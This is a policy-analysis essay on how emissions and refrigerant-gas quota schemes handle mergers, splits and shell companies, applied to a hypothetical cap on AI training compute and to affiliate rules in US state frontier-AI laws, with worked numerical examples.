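| EU right to produce HFCs | A company's production in 2011–2013 | The holder can transfer the right, with official approval | Extra rights, if a national authority requests them |
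| US allowances to import HFCs | A company's three highest years in 2011–2019 | Companies with a common owner get a single allocation | From a set-aside, which later counts as an artificial history |

### Quotas attached to a site

In the EU Emissions Trading System, operators of factories and power stations must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Many industrial sites receive some allowances free, to discourage companies from moving production to countries with weaker climate rules. The free allocation does not cap a site's emissions, because the operator can buy more allowances. But it is worth money, so the law must specify who receives it.

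Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/331*, authorities calculate a site's allowances by multiplying its historical output by a benchmark, a set number of allowances per tonne of product. For 2026–2030 allowances, historical output is the site's median annual output over 2019–2023.

The regulation applies to "installations", meaning technical units on a site, and defines mergers and splits in the same physical terms. Two installations merge only if they already have permits, are technically connected, operate on the same site and end up under one permit. An installation splits only if its parts receive separate permits and have different operators.

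A takeover usually meets neither definition. If a glassmaker buys a rival with three distant factories, each factory keeps its own history and its own free allocation. The European Commission's *Guidance on allocation for mergers and splits* (2019) confirms that distant, unconnected sites do not count as merged just because one operator has acquired them. Since the quota is attached to the site, whoever owns the company, the takeover is no reason to recalculate it.

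The difficulty is then deciding where a site ends. The European Court of Justice ruled that a coal store about 800 metres from a power station, on the other side of a public road, belonged to the same installation. A conveyor belt connected the two, and the power station could not run without it. According to the Commission's guidance, a link by lorries on a public road would not normally be enough. These disputes can be awkward, but an inspector can check physical connections in person, which is easier than tracing shareholders.

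Some sales fall outside the definitions. If an operator sells one furnace to a neighbouring installation that already has a permit, authorities treat the sale as a fall in output at one site and a rise at the other. They do the same if one of the two parts leaves the trading system.

The entitlement to free allowances also ends the day after an installation closes permanently. That year's allocation is reduced in proportion to the time remaining, so an operator that closes a factory on 30 June loses about half of it. The operator cannot carry the factory's history to another site.

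### A glassworks split in two

Suppose a glassworks has two furnaces that make the same kind of bottle. In every year from 2019 to 2023, furnace A made 60,000 tonnes and furnace B made 40,000. If the benchmark is 0.4 allowances per tonne (an invented figure) and we ignore the law's other adjustments, the glassworks receives 40,000 free allowances a year. In 2027 the company sells furnace B to a new operator, which obtains its own permit.

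Both operators must submit verified data for 2019–2023 as if the split had happened at the start of 2019. The authority then bases each operator's allocation on the history of the equipment that operator now runs. From 2028, the first full calendar year after the split, the seller receives 24,000 allowances for furnace A and the buyer receives 16,000 for furnace B. Furnace B's history counts toward the buyer's allocation and no longer toward the seller's, even though the buyer did not operate the furnace in any of those years.

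Adjusting legal quotas when operators merge or split uses the same arithmetic as a voluntary base-year recalculation, except that an authority decides the result and each operator's gain would be a loss to somebody else.

The example gives a neat result because output never changed. Suppose instead that each furnace ran at half capacity for two of the five years while its operator made repairs.

| Output (tonnes) | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Median | Free allowances a year |
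|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace A | 60,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 24,000 |
| Furnace B | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Whole glassworks | 80,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 32,000 |

The furnaces' outputs add up to the glassworks' total in every year, as the guidance requires, but their medians do not add up to the glassworks' median. The glassworks receives 32,000 free allowances before the split, and the two operators receive 40,000 between them afterwards, although glass production has not increased. With other figures, the split could reduce the total allowances.

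Until 2024, the law prevented windfalls from mergers and splits by requiring the total allocation to stay the same. The European Commission's 2024 regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/331 removed that requirement, to make the rules easier to apply and to allow different totals where a case justifies them. Operators still can't count on keeping a windfall, because the Commission reviews every allocation after a split, and later adjustments for actual output may remove it. But the protection now depends on the Commission's judgement rather than a fixed rule.

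The United Kingdom's separate trading system has its own version of this rule. According to Better Regulation's *Article 25 Mergers and splits*, it applies when the regulator approves the transfer of a site's emissions permit. The new operator may give up the free allocation for the equipment it takes over, in which case the rule and its reporting duties do not apply.

### Quotas attached to a company

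An importer of refrigerant gas may have nothing but an office and a rented warehouse, so a quota for imports can hardly attach to a site. The European Union (2024), in its regulation on fluorinated gases, attaches it to the company's sales record. Each producer or importer has a reference value, which is the annual average of the HFCs it has lawfully placed on the EU market since 2015, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Commission updates these values at least every three years and calculates the main part of each company's quota as follows:

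quota = 89% × reference value × (this year's EU maximum ÷ 176.7 million tonnes)

The maximum is 42.9 million tonnes for 2026 and 21.7 million for 2027. An importer with a reference value of 1 million tonnes therefore gets a quota of about 216,000 tonnes in 2026 and 109,000 in 2027. It must also pay €3 per tonne of quota.

Since the record belongs to the company, the law provides a way to transfer it. A company may notify the Commission that another has permanently succeeded to, or acquired, the relevant part of its business, and the reference values of both then change. Suppose the importer sells a division that accounts for 400,000 tonnes of its reference value. The importer's value falls to 600,000 tonnes and the buyer's rises by 400,000, so in 2027 the importer can sell about 65,000 tonnes and the buyer about 44,000 based on the importer's past record.

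The regulation has no formula for dividing the record of past sales. This matters little if the division kept separate books, but two divisions that shared a warehouse and a customer list could divide them in several defensible ways. The Commission may ask for documents.

A company with a reference value can also transfer some or all of a year's quota without selling any part of its business. The recipient cannot transfer that quota again.

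The EU's separate limit on producing HFCs more closely resembles a cap set relative to a base year. From 2025 to 2028, a producer may make up to 60% of its 2011–2013 annual average each year. The share falls to 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 and 15% in 2036, while the base period stays fixed. A producer that averaged 10 million tonnes can make 6 million tonnes a year through 2028 and 3 million from 2029.

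A producer can transfer these rights to another company in the same member state if the Commission and the national authorities approve. The transfer changes who holds the rights but not the 2011–2013 figures. A law can therefore provide the practical benefit of recalculation after a sale without changing any company's historical figures, provided an authority keeps a reliable register of who holds which rights.

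The US scheme also bases quotas on past activity, but uses a different formula. Under *40 CFR Part 84*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averages each importer's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, divides that average by the total for all companies, and gives the importer that share of the national pool.

If several companies have a common owner, EPA adds their records together before choosing the group's three highest years. This can reduce the group's quota. Suppose company X imported 100 units a year in 2011–2013 and 40 a year afterwards, while company Y imported 40 a year until 2016 and 100 a year in 2017–2019. Each company's three highest years average 100, so separately their figures add up to 200. Under one owner, the figure is 140, because that is the most they imported together in any year.

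EPA's rules also state that an allowance is not a property right, so a group that lost quota in this way would probably struggle to argue that the government had taken something it owned.

According to the EPA's *Transfers of allowances*, a company can use allowances issued to another company without going through the transfer procedure if it majority-owns that company or the two share a common owner. A buyer that acquires a majority stake in an importer can therefore use the importer's allowances without applying to transfer them.

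### One owner with many companies

The best-documented abuse of these schemes involved creating new companies rather than buying existing ones. In the EU's HFC scheme, companies first receive quota based on their past sales. The remainder goes into a reserve, which all eligible applicants share equally, regardless of size.

Suppose the reserve holds 1 million tonnes and 100 companies apply, so each gets 10,000. One owner then registers nine more companies. There are now 109 applicants with about 9,174 tonnes each, and the owner's ten companies hold 91,743 between them. The owner's quota is now about nine times its original size, while each of the other 99 applicants has lost about 8%.

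A Commission evaluation published by the Council of the European Union found that some owners had registered several "mailbox" companies to collect several shares of the reserve. As a result, the number of companies importing HFCs in bulk rose more than twentyfold between 2012 and 2019, and genuine gas traders were left with very small shares.

The abuse also weakened enforcement. Companies needed independent verification of their reports only above 10,000 tonnes, and by 2019 the reserve had so many applicants that each share fell below that level. In 2021, 78% of quota holders did not need verification. They accounted for 12.6% of the reported quantity, so most of the gas was still subject to checks, although the companies most likely to be shells were largely exempt.

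*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/661* was the first response. It identified one owner registering several companies as a way to get around the quota rules, and required authorities to treat companies with the same beneficial owner as a single applicant to the reserve. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, directly or through other companies.

Applications to the reserve fell for 2020 and 2021, which suggests the rule had some effect. Still, the evaluation found many quota holders with no apparent connection to the gas trade, including several registered at the same address.

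The 2019 rule also left a gap, because a shell company that sold gas under its share of the reserve built up a sales record and could later earn a reference value of its own. The European Commission (2023) set the reference values for 2024 without considering who owned the companies, so an owner could lose the extra shares of the reserve but keep the extra sales records those shares had produced.

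The 2024 regulation closed this gap by also applying the single-owner rule to reference values. It allows only one company per physical address and requires applicants to the reserve to have three consecutive years' experience of trading chemicals or servicing cooling, heat-pump or fire-protection equipment. A newly created shell company would find it hard to meet the experience requirement.

Under the US rules, two companies are commonly owned if one person holds at least 30% of each, or if close relatives hold a majority of each. The family test stops an owner from avoiding the rule by putting a second company in a spouse's name. A person with 29% of several companies would not meet the 30% threshold, but EPA also combines companies under shared corporate control.

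How much there is to gain from splitting a company depends on the formula for its quota.

| How the law calculates the quota | Effect of splitting one company or site in two |
|---|---|
| Average over a fixed set of years | None, because the parts add up to the whole |
| Median year | The total may rise, fall or stay the same |
| Three highest years | The total rises or stays the same, unless the law counts the parts together |
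| Equal share for each applicant | The total rises, unless the law counts the parts together |

The last formula therefore needs an ownership test, while the first gains little from one. The test's drawback is that authorities must investigate who controls each company, which may involve foreign registers and nominee shareholders. A plain average avoids most of that work but gives no quota to a company with no history.

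There seems to be no equally well-documented case of a company buying another mainly for its HFC quota. One likely reason is that the EU and the United States let companies transfer quota directly, so a company that wants more can often get it without taking on another firm's staff and debts. The single-owner rule also makes such a purchase less attractive in the EU, since buying a second applicant to the reserve doesn't bring a second share.

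### Newcomers without a history

All the schemes make some provision for newcomers, and those provisions affect what a buyer acquires.

The EU Emissions Trading System treats a new site's output in its first full calendar year as its historical output. The site receives allowances from the reserve until the reserve runs out. If it later merges with an older neighbouring site, the merged installation's baseline contains only the older site's output, because the newer site did not exist in the baseline years. The authority then accounts for the newer site's production under the rules on changes in output, so the merged operator does not lose that site's allocation just because it has no baseline.

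In voluntary reporting, by contrast, buying a young plant counts as growth. A free allocation has to support the plant's current production, so the law can't enter a zero for the years before it opened.

EPA first gave allowances to new entrants to the HFC market on 31 March 2022, according to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Allowances and Penalties for 2025*. For 2024 onwards, it converts each entrant's 2023 allocation into an artificial historical average. Suppose established companies received allowances equal to 80% of their historical average in 2023, and a newcomer received 80,000 allowances. EPA divides 80,000 by 0.8 and treats the newcomer as if its average were 100,000. The newcomer's quota then shrinks at the same rate as everyone else's.

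A buyer can inherit this artificial history, but only with permission. If an importer with a historical average of 500,000 acquires the newcomer and EPA has approved the acquisition, the importer's figure becomes 600,000. To prevent double counting, EPA ignores any actual imports by the newcomer in 2011–2019. (The rule does not apply if those imports would have earned the newcomer a higher figure than its artificial history.)

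The approval requirement is a sensible safeguard. The government created the newcomer's history to bring new competitors into the market, and without the requirement an established importer could buy those competitors and keep their quota.

### Who answers for the past

The laws are much less detailed on inherited liabilities than on inherited entitlements. In the EU Emissions Trading System, an operator that has received too many free allowances must return them. If it doesn't, the authority has the excess deducted from the operator's future allocation.

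Suppose the glassworks company received 6,000 too many allowances before it sold furnace B, and has not returned them. The entitlement to 16,000 allowances a year moves to the buyer with the furnace. The debt stays with the operator that received the excess, so the authority deducts 6,000 from the 24,000 allowances that the seller would have received for furnace A. If the seller had sold the two furnaces to different operators, it would have no future allocation to reduce, and the authority would have to recover the allowances another way. The article on mergers and splits transfers the history to the buyers but has no rule for transferring the debt.

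The form of the sale can change this result. If the buyer purchases the whole operating company instead of just its furnaces, the operator remains the same legal person and still owes the 6,000 allowances. The buyer bears the cost indirectly and would presumably ask for a lower price. The free allocation for the furnaces is the same in either case.

The EU's HFC rules have a similar gap. A penalty for breaking the rules can reduce a company's quota, but the succession clause covers only reference values and does not settle whether the penalty follows the business to its new owner. If the penalty stays with the seller, a company could transfer its sales record to a successor and leave the reduction with a business that no longer trades.

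The US rules protect against a different kind of evasion, in which a trader has a shell company sign the customs forms to avoid responsibility. The definition of importer includes the consignee and the actual owner of the gas as well as the importer of record. Unless the importer of record had the necessary allowances and used them, everyone who meets the definition is jointly and severally liable, so EPA can pursue any of them for the full penalty. Each kilogram over the limit is a separate violation.

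That definition covers the parties to a shipment, so it excludes someone who buys the importing company a year later. Ordinary company law would usually decide how much of the old liability the buyer bears.

Sparse liability rules cause limited harm in these schemes because the authorities issue a new quota every year, and most of a company's activity under earlier quotas does not affect how much it may sell or emit now. A cumulative cap on training compute would never reset, so the law itself would have to specify who inherits a developer's past use.

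## Buying and spinning off AI labs under a compute cap

If a government capped training compute and one AI lab then bought another, the regulator would have to decide how much compute the merged firm may use and whose past training counts against that limit. The answers depend on the form of the cap. In the invented example below, Lab A buys Lab B on 30 June 2028. All figures are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

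| Training compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| Lab B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Both labs train at a steady rate within each year, so B uses 3 units in 2028 before the deal and 3 after it.

### One deal under three caps

Under a base-year-relative cap of four times 2026 use, A may use 40 units a year and B may use 8. Both comply on their own. After the deal, A's 2028 ledger includes its own 38 units and the 3 that B uses from July. If nobody recalculates the base year, A's limit stays at 40, and its total of 41 breaches the cap even though neither lab has changed its plans.

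The all-year method counts B for the whole of 2026 and 2028, which raises A's base-year figure to 12 and its limit to 48. The merged firm uses 44, so it complies with 4 units to spare, the same as the two labs' combined margin before the deal. The pro-rata method adds only half of B's 2026 use, which gives a limit of 44. Use under this method is 41, so the firm also complies.

Suppose instead that the law allows every developer 40 units a year. If the merged firm gets one allowance, it breaches the cap whether the regulator counts B's compute from July (41 units) or for the whole year (44 units). Recalculating the base year doesn't change this, because the cap is a fixed number.

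Under a cumulative cap of 100 units since the start of 2026, A itself has used 68 units by the end of 2028. If A must also count everything B has used since the start of 2026, its total is 80 and it has 20 left. If A must count only what B has used since the deal, its total is 71 and it has 29 left. The difference is the 9 units that B used before A owned it.

| Form of cap | A alone | B alone | Merged firm, counting B only after the deal | Merged firm, counting B's whole year or history |
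|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times 2026 use | 38 of 40 | 6 of 8 | 41 of 40 (no recalculation) | 44 of 48 (all-year recalculation) |
| 40 a year | 38 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 41 of 40 | 44 of 40 |
| 100 since the start of 2026 | 68 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Only the base-year-relative cap, with recalculation, lets the two labs use as much compute together after the deal as before it. Under the annual cap, their joint limit falls from 80 to 40 units. Under the cumulative cap, their remaining allowance falls from 120 units (32 for A and 88 for B) to 20 or 29. A would therefore have a strong reason to keep B as a separate company with its own limit.

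Whether a merged firm should keep both labs' compute limits depends on the purpose of the cap. If the aim is to limit the industry's total compute, the firm should keep both, because a merger should leave the total unchanged. If the aim is to stop any one developer from getting too far ahead, the firm should get one limit, because with both it could train a model that neither lab could have trained alone. When a cap is set relative to base-year compute, recalculating it after a merger keeps the industry total unchanged but lets the largest developer grow by acquisition.

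The timing of a deal also matters under an annual cap. If A bought B on 31 December and the regulator counted B's compute for the whole year, training that was lawful when each lab did it would put the merged firm over its limit, with no time left to cut back. If the regulator counted B's compute only from the date of the deal, B could finish its large training runs just before the sale and keep them off A's ledger. A law could avoid both problems by letting the two labs keep separate allowances until the end of the calendar year.

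### Buying a lab for its limit

Under the base-year-relative cap, A can buy B, close it and keep the limit of 48. The emissions rules treat a closure as organic decline, so B's 2 units stay in A's base-year figure. A can then use all 48 units for its own training, 8 more than before the purchase. A has bought these 8 units of headroom, or permission to train, which come from B's base-year compute.

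The same rule does no harm in voluntary emissions reporting, because a closed plant has stopped emitting, but under a cap, closing the lab lets someone else use its limit.

The two labs' joint limit stays at 48 after the purchase, but their actual use could rise from 44 to 48. The effect is larger if the acquired lab has stopped training. Suppose Lab C used 5 units in 2026 and none since, leaving its limit of 20 unused. If A buys C, A's limit rises to 60 and the industry's total use could rise by 20, so C might be worth more for its 2026 logs than for its technology.

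The EU Emissions Trading System deals with this by ending a site's free allocation when the site closes. That rule would be harder to apply to an AI lab, because training can move between data centres and a lab can exist with very few staff. A could keep a small office open under B's name and run its own training there.

Under the annual and cumulative caps, A gains headroom by buying B only if B keeps a separate limit, rather than the merged firm having a single one. With a separate limit, B would have 34 units of its annual allowance to spare in 2028, and A could use them by moving some of its own training into B.

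### Labs without a useful base year

Many developers will have trained little or nothing in any base year a law might choose now. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models are above 10²⁶ FLOP, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Suppose Lab D opens in 2027 and uses 5 units in 2028, within the legal limit of 8 for newcomers. A buys D instead of B. Under the emissions rules, A would not recalculate its base-year figure because D did not exist in 2026. Both labs complied with their limits before the deal, but if they continue at their 2028 rate, the merged firm will use 43 units a year and exceed its limit of 40.

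A significance threshold based on 2026 figures would miss this deal, because D adds nothing to A's 2026 compute, even though it adds 13% to A's current use. The rules for a compute ledger should therefore require comparing a deal's size with recent use as well as base-year use.

The regulator could also give D an artificial history, as EPA does for new importers of refrigerant gases. Dividing D's limit of 8 by four gives D a base-year figure of 2, and the merged firm's limit becomes 48. But newcomers' limits would then be worth selling. A founder could open one lab after another, get a limit of 8 units a year for each, and sell all the labs to A. A compute regulator would therefore need a power like EPA's to approve such acquisitions.

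Fast growth can also make a real base-year figure useless. *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for $60B* quotes a post by Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant. Cursor wrote that less than six months after releasing Composer, its first agentic coding model, it had released a version with over 20 times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and another with additional pretraining. Reinforcement learning is only part of a model's training compute, so the total may have grown less. Still, a company whose training compute grew at close to that rate would reach a fourfold limit within months.

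An old base year also gives buyers a perverse incentive to choose declining labs over growing ones. A lab that trained heavily in 2026 but now trains little adds much more to the buyer's compute limit than to its compute use, while a fast-growing lab does the opposite.

A later base year would help, because a cap of twice 2027 use gives A and B the same limits as a cap of four times 2026 use and also gives D a base-year figure. But if labs knew in advance that 2027 would be the base year, every extra unit they used in 2027 would raise their annual cap by 2 units from then on. The regulator would therefore have to choose a year that had already ended.

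### Spinning a lab off

Suppose the merged firm took over B's whole history and then, on 1 January 2029, spins B off as an independent company.

Under the annual cap, splitting a company in two raises the joint limit from 40 to 80, because each new company gets its own allowance of 40. This is reasonable if the two companies are independent, since neither can use more than 40. If the same people control both, the split has doubled their allowance, and a split into ten companies would raise it to 400.

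Under the base-year-relative cap, the spin-off creates no new headroom. The joint base-year figure of 12 divides into 10 and 2, and the limits are again 40 and 8. The division is easy here because B once kept its own records. A research unit that had always shared chips and models with the rest of the lab would have no separate base-year figure, and the two companies might prefer to assign most of the base-year compute to whichever of them expected to grow faster.

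The cumulative cap is the most difficult. The merged firm has used 80 units and has 20 left. The regulator could treat the 80 used units in at least three ways.

| Treatment of the joint history | Parent's total | Spun-off unit's total | Left for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It all stays with the parent | 80 | 0 | 20 + 100 = 120 |
| The unit takes the compute it used itself | 68 | 12 | 32 + 88 = 120 |
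| Both answer for all of it | 80 | 80 | 20 + 20 = 40 |

Leaving a spun-off unit's compute history with the parent is the simplest option and the easiest to abuse. A lab near its limit could move its researchers and best models into a new company with an empty ledger and then wind up the parent. Moving the history with the unit is fairer, but requires records of which part of the business ran each job.

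If both companies keep the same models, the regulator should arguably count all 80 units against each company, because each can build on everything that compute produced. The regulator would then have to mark the shared entries to avoid counting them twice in industry totals.

Dividing the history differently changes how much headroom each company gets, but the total is always 120 as long as no compute is counted twice. The extra 100 comes from the second company's new limit. To prevent any increase, the law would have to divide the limit as well as the history. For example, the parent could keep 85 units of the original limit and the spun-off company could take 15, leaving them with 17 and 3 units of headroom respectively.

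That would be harsh on B, which had a limit of 100 before A bought it. A better rule would restore a lab's old limit if it had been an independent developer before the purchase, and make a newly created unit share its parent's limit. Buying and later releasing a lab would then have no lasting effect on the total, and a company could not create new allowances by dividing itself.

### Affiliates in state AI laws

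All these results depend on when the law treats two companies as one developer. US states have already had to answer a similar question in laws that require developers to disclose how they manage risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines an affiliate as a person (which can be a company) "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person, directly or through intermediaries. The act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), does not set a minimum shareholding for control.

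SB 53 uses this definition only to add up revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (1 unit in the example). It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have additional duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

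Under SB 53, affiliates' revenue counts towards making an AI lab a large developer, even if it doesn't come from AI. SpaceX, which now owns the AI lab xAI, had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Nearly 70% of that came from its satellite internet business, Starlink, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Starlink's revenue therefore helps make xAI a large developer.

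The act counts compute separately for each model, including the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes later. It does not pool the compute of affiliates. If two sister companies each train a model with 0.6 units, neither is a frontier developer, although the group has used 1.2 units.

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came closer to a company-wide measure. It covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced these spending thresholds with California's revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)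 identifies the amending law as Senate Bill 8828.

The New York State Assembly's version of the bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of an affiliate almost word for word. It also defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which could allow New York to treat two firms that train a model together as one developer even if neither controls the other. The bill does not specify how closely the firms must cooperate.

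Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, with annual independent audits for large developers. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again uses affiliates only to add up revenue. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record their compute assumptions and their affiliates' revenue in a memorandum.

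None of these definitions specifies how to treat a deal that closes mid-year. Suppose that in mid-2028 a lab with 2027 revenue of $100 million joins a group with 2027 revenue of $10 billion. On the most natural reading, the lab becomes a large developer as soon as it joins, because its new affiliates' revenue from the previous calendar year counts. On the same reading, a lab that leaves the group stops being large at once. A compute cap would have to be more explicit, since a few months could determine whether a developer had broken the law.

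### Treating a group as one developer

A compute cap could use the affiliate definition and apply one limit to all companies under common control. This is the most direct way to stop owners from multiplying their allowances by splitting a company, as some did to exploit the EU's reserve of refrigerant quota. It also prevents an owner from using an acquired lab's spare annual or cumulative allowance.

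SpaceX's purchase of xAI is a good test of the rule. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk ran the companies on both sides of each deal. Morningstar reports that he held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, and SpaceX's *S-1/A* confirms that he could still decide shareholder votes after the company went public. If the ledger had grouped companies under common control, neither deal would have changed it. Without grouping, SpaceX and xAI could have had separate allowances until February 2026 and then lost one through a reorganisation that left Musk in charge of both.

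SpaceX's financial accounts already work this way. Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika* reports that SpaceX treated these purchases as transactions between entities under common control and revised its accounts for all the periods shown, not just from the date of each deal. SpaceX's 2023 and 2024 figures therefore include xAI's losses and differ from those it disclosed earlier, as *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) points out.

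These accounts are a close financial parallel to base-year recalculation. They also avoid the usual conflict between comparability and responsibility, because the revised history covers the same businesses in every period and the same person controlled them throughout.

Grouping can be too broad. An investment fund with majority stakes in three rival labs would get one limit for all three, even if they shared no staff, code or models. Grouping can also be too narrow if, for example, a cloud provider owns a quarter of a lab and supplies all its chips, because the provider might have a large say in what the lab trains without legally controlling it. A fixed ownership threshold would make the rule more predictable, but owners could then keep their stakes just below it.

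A common-control rule also treats labs as separate developers until control passes, even if they already train models together. SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership in April 2026 to speed up Cursor's model training. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) reported in June that they were already training Composer together on Colossus, xAI's data centre complex. Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026) describes Grok 4.5 as the first model they built together. According to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), they launched it in July, and the acquisition took effect on 14 August. If control did not pass until then, the rule would have treated SpaceX and Cursor as separate developers throughout this work.

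*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* offers a way to fill this gap. Under its definition, a developer can include several legal entities in formal partnership, so they can't avoid a threshold by dividing a model's development between them. SpaceX and Cursor would have been one developer for their joint models from April. The definition depends on a formal agreement, so it might not cover looser cooperation.

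The regulator would still have to decide whose ledger should include a joint run. Counting it against the owner of the chips would not work, because SpaceX also sells computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and its competitors' training would then count against its own cap. Counting it against whichever partner ran the job would let the partners choose the one with more room under its cap.

Counting a joint run in full against both labs removes that choice, and is reasonable if both can use the resulting model. If the labs later merge, the regulator has to subtract the duplicate. Suppose 2 of Lab A's 38 units and 2 of Lab B's 6 came from the same joint run in the spring of 2028. The merged firm's use for the year is then 42 units, not 44.

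### Carrying a lab's history over

Under a cumulative cap, the main argument for transferring a lab's compute history to its buyer is that the buyer gets what the compute produced, including models, data and experience. Without such a rule, a lab that had used 95 of its 100 units could sell its whole business to a new company, whose count would start at zero.

The argument against counting an acquired lab's past training compute toward the buyer's total is that it holds the buyer responsible for training it did not choose. Some of that training may have failed and left nothing of value. Past compute also becomes a less reliable measure of what a lab can do as algorithms improve.

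A larger practical objection is that carrying over an acquired lab's past compute use under a single limit would in effect ban mergers between large developers. If Lab A, which has used 68 units, buys a lab that has used 95, its total becomes 163 against a cap of 100. The merged firm could do no more training, so A would be unlikely to buy the lab even if it were failing and nobody else wanted it. Some governments might want to ban such mergers, but they should decide that openly rather than through an accounting rule.

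Adding the two limits together as well would give the merged firm 200 − 163 = 37 units. This preserves the total the labs could have used separately, but lets one developer use all of it. This approach would suit a cap on the industry's total better than a cap meant to limit the leading developer.

The rule should keep a lab's training history with its business, whether the buyer acquires the company or only its assets. Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reported that Cursor would become a wholly owned subsidiary, so the company that did the earlier training would continue to exist and could keep its ledger. If SpaceX had bought only Cursor's models, code and equipment, a rule tied to the legal entity would have left the training history with the old company.

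The rule also has to work for a chain of deals. Cursor was still buying companies the day before its own sale closed, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Suppose Lab B had bought a small lab with a history of 1 unit just before A bought B. If the rule transferred only the compute B had used itself, A would inherit 12 units and the small lab's unit would disappear. B has to pass on its whole balance of 13, including what it inherited.

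### Barring purchased headroom

Under the base-year-relative cap, carrying history over benefits the buyer, so a regulator might want to restrict the buyer's gain. One option is to set the merged firm's limit at Lab A's limit or the two labs' combined use in the year of the deal, whichever is higher. After buying Lab B, A would then get 44 units instead of 48. A would gain nothing from buying the inactive Lab C, because their combined use would be 38 and A's limit would stay at 40.

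This rule lets A continue both labs' work without acquiring their unused limits. But the labs could get around it by training more than they needed before the sale. If A used 40 units in 2028 and B used 8, the combined figure would be 48 again. The rule would also penalise a lab for staying well within its limit.

Measuring use over the 12 months before the deal would make the figure harder to inflate, but it would already be out of date. From July 2027 to June 2028, A used 29 units and B used 5, a total of 34. The merged firm's limit would therefore stay at 40, although the two labs were already training at a combined rate of 44 a year. In a fast-growing industry, the regulator has to choose between a recent measure that companies can inflate and an older one that is too low.

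A ban would also make little sense if the law let developers trade their limits directly, as the EU and the United States allow for refrigerant gases, because A could then buy 8 units from B without buying the lab. Again, whether trading is acceptable depends on whether the cap is meant to limit the industry's total compute or the largest developer's.

### Notice before closing

The regulator could require both labs to submit their ledgers before a deal closes. It could then check the logs while the two companies still kept separate systems, set the merged firm's limit and remove any duplicate entries. The buyer would also learn its new limit before committing to the deal. If A had known it would share one annual allowance with B, it could have postponed a training run or delayed the deal until January.

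SB 53 applies a similar principle. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider how well people can tell in advance whether the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify the answer, and advance notice would help with both.

New York requires notice of a transfer, but not in advance. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who owned that much of the owner or its predecessors in the previous five years.

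These lists would help a regulator trace a lab's history, but the statement does not have to include past compute. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, very little compared with a $60 billion acquisition.

The objections to advance notice are that it delays deals and may reveal commercial plans. The delay may not matter much for a large acquisition. SpaceX announced its agreement to buy Cursor about two months before the deal closed, which would have left time for a 30-day notice period. Delay is a greater problem for small purchases, like the one Cursor was making the day before, because the buyer may want to close quickly. A law could exempt purchases of labs whose recent compute was below a set level, provided it added together the compute of labs bought by the same buyer.

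A notice requirement that began only when the companies agreed to merge would still have come too late for the joint training. In April, SpaceX had obtained the right either to buy Cursor or to pay it $10 billion to work together. The requirement would therefore have to cover training partnerships and options to buy as well as completed merger agreements.

### A buyer outside the agreement

Suppose the merged firm sells B's business on 1 January 2029 to a company in a country that has not joined the cap. If B's past compute use is transferred with the business under the cumulative cap, the seller's total falls from 80 to 68 units and its headroom rises by 12, from 20 to 32. The cap no longer covers B's business, and the buyer can train as much as it likes.

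When the buyer is outside the agreement, the regulator can prevent the seller's gain by leaving all 80 units on the seller's ledger. Under the base-year-relative cap, it would instead have to remove B's 2 units from the seller's base-year figure, which lowers the limit from 48 to 40. Otherwise the seller's limit would still include an allowance for a lab that now trains abroad. Neither adjustment would restrict what the buyer does with B.

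A law can reach some foreign buyers through their customers. New York's act covers frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in the state. Crowell & Moring argue that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which would include every major frontier developer. Cooley is more cautious about California, because its act has no express territorial scope and the state's courts generally presume that its laws do not apply elsewhere. A buyer that trained and used its models entirely abroad could probably avoid all three laws.

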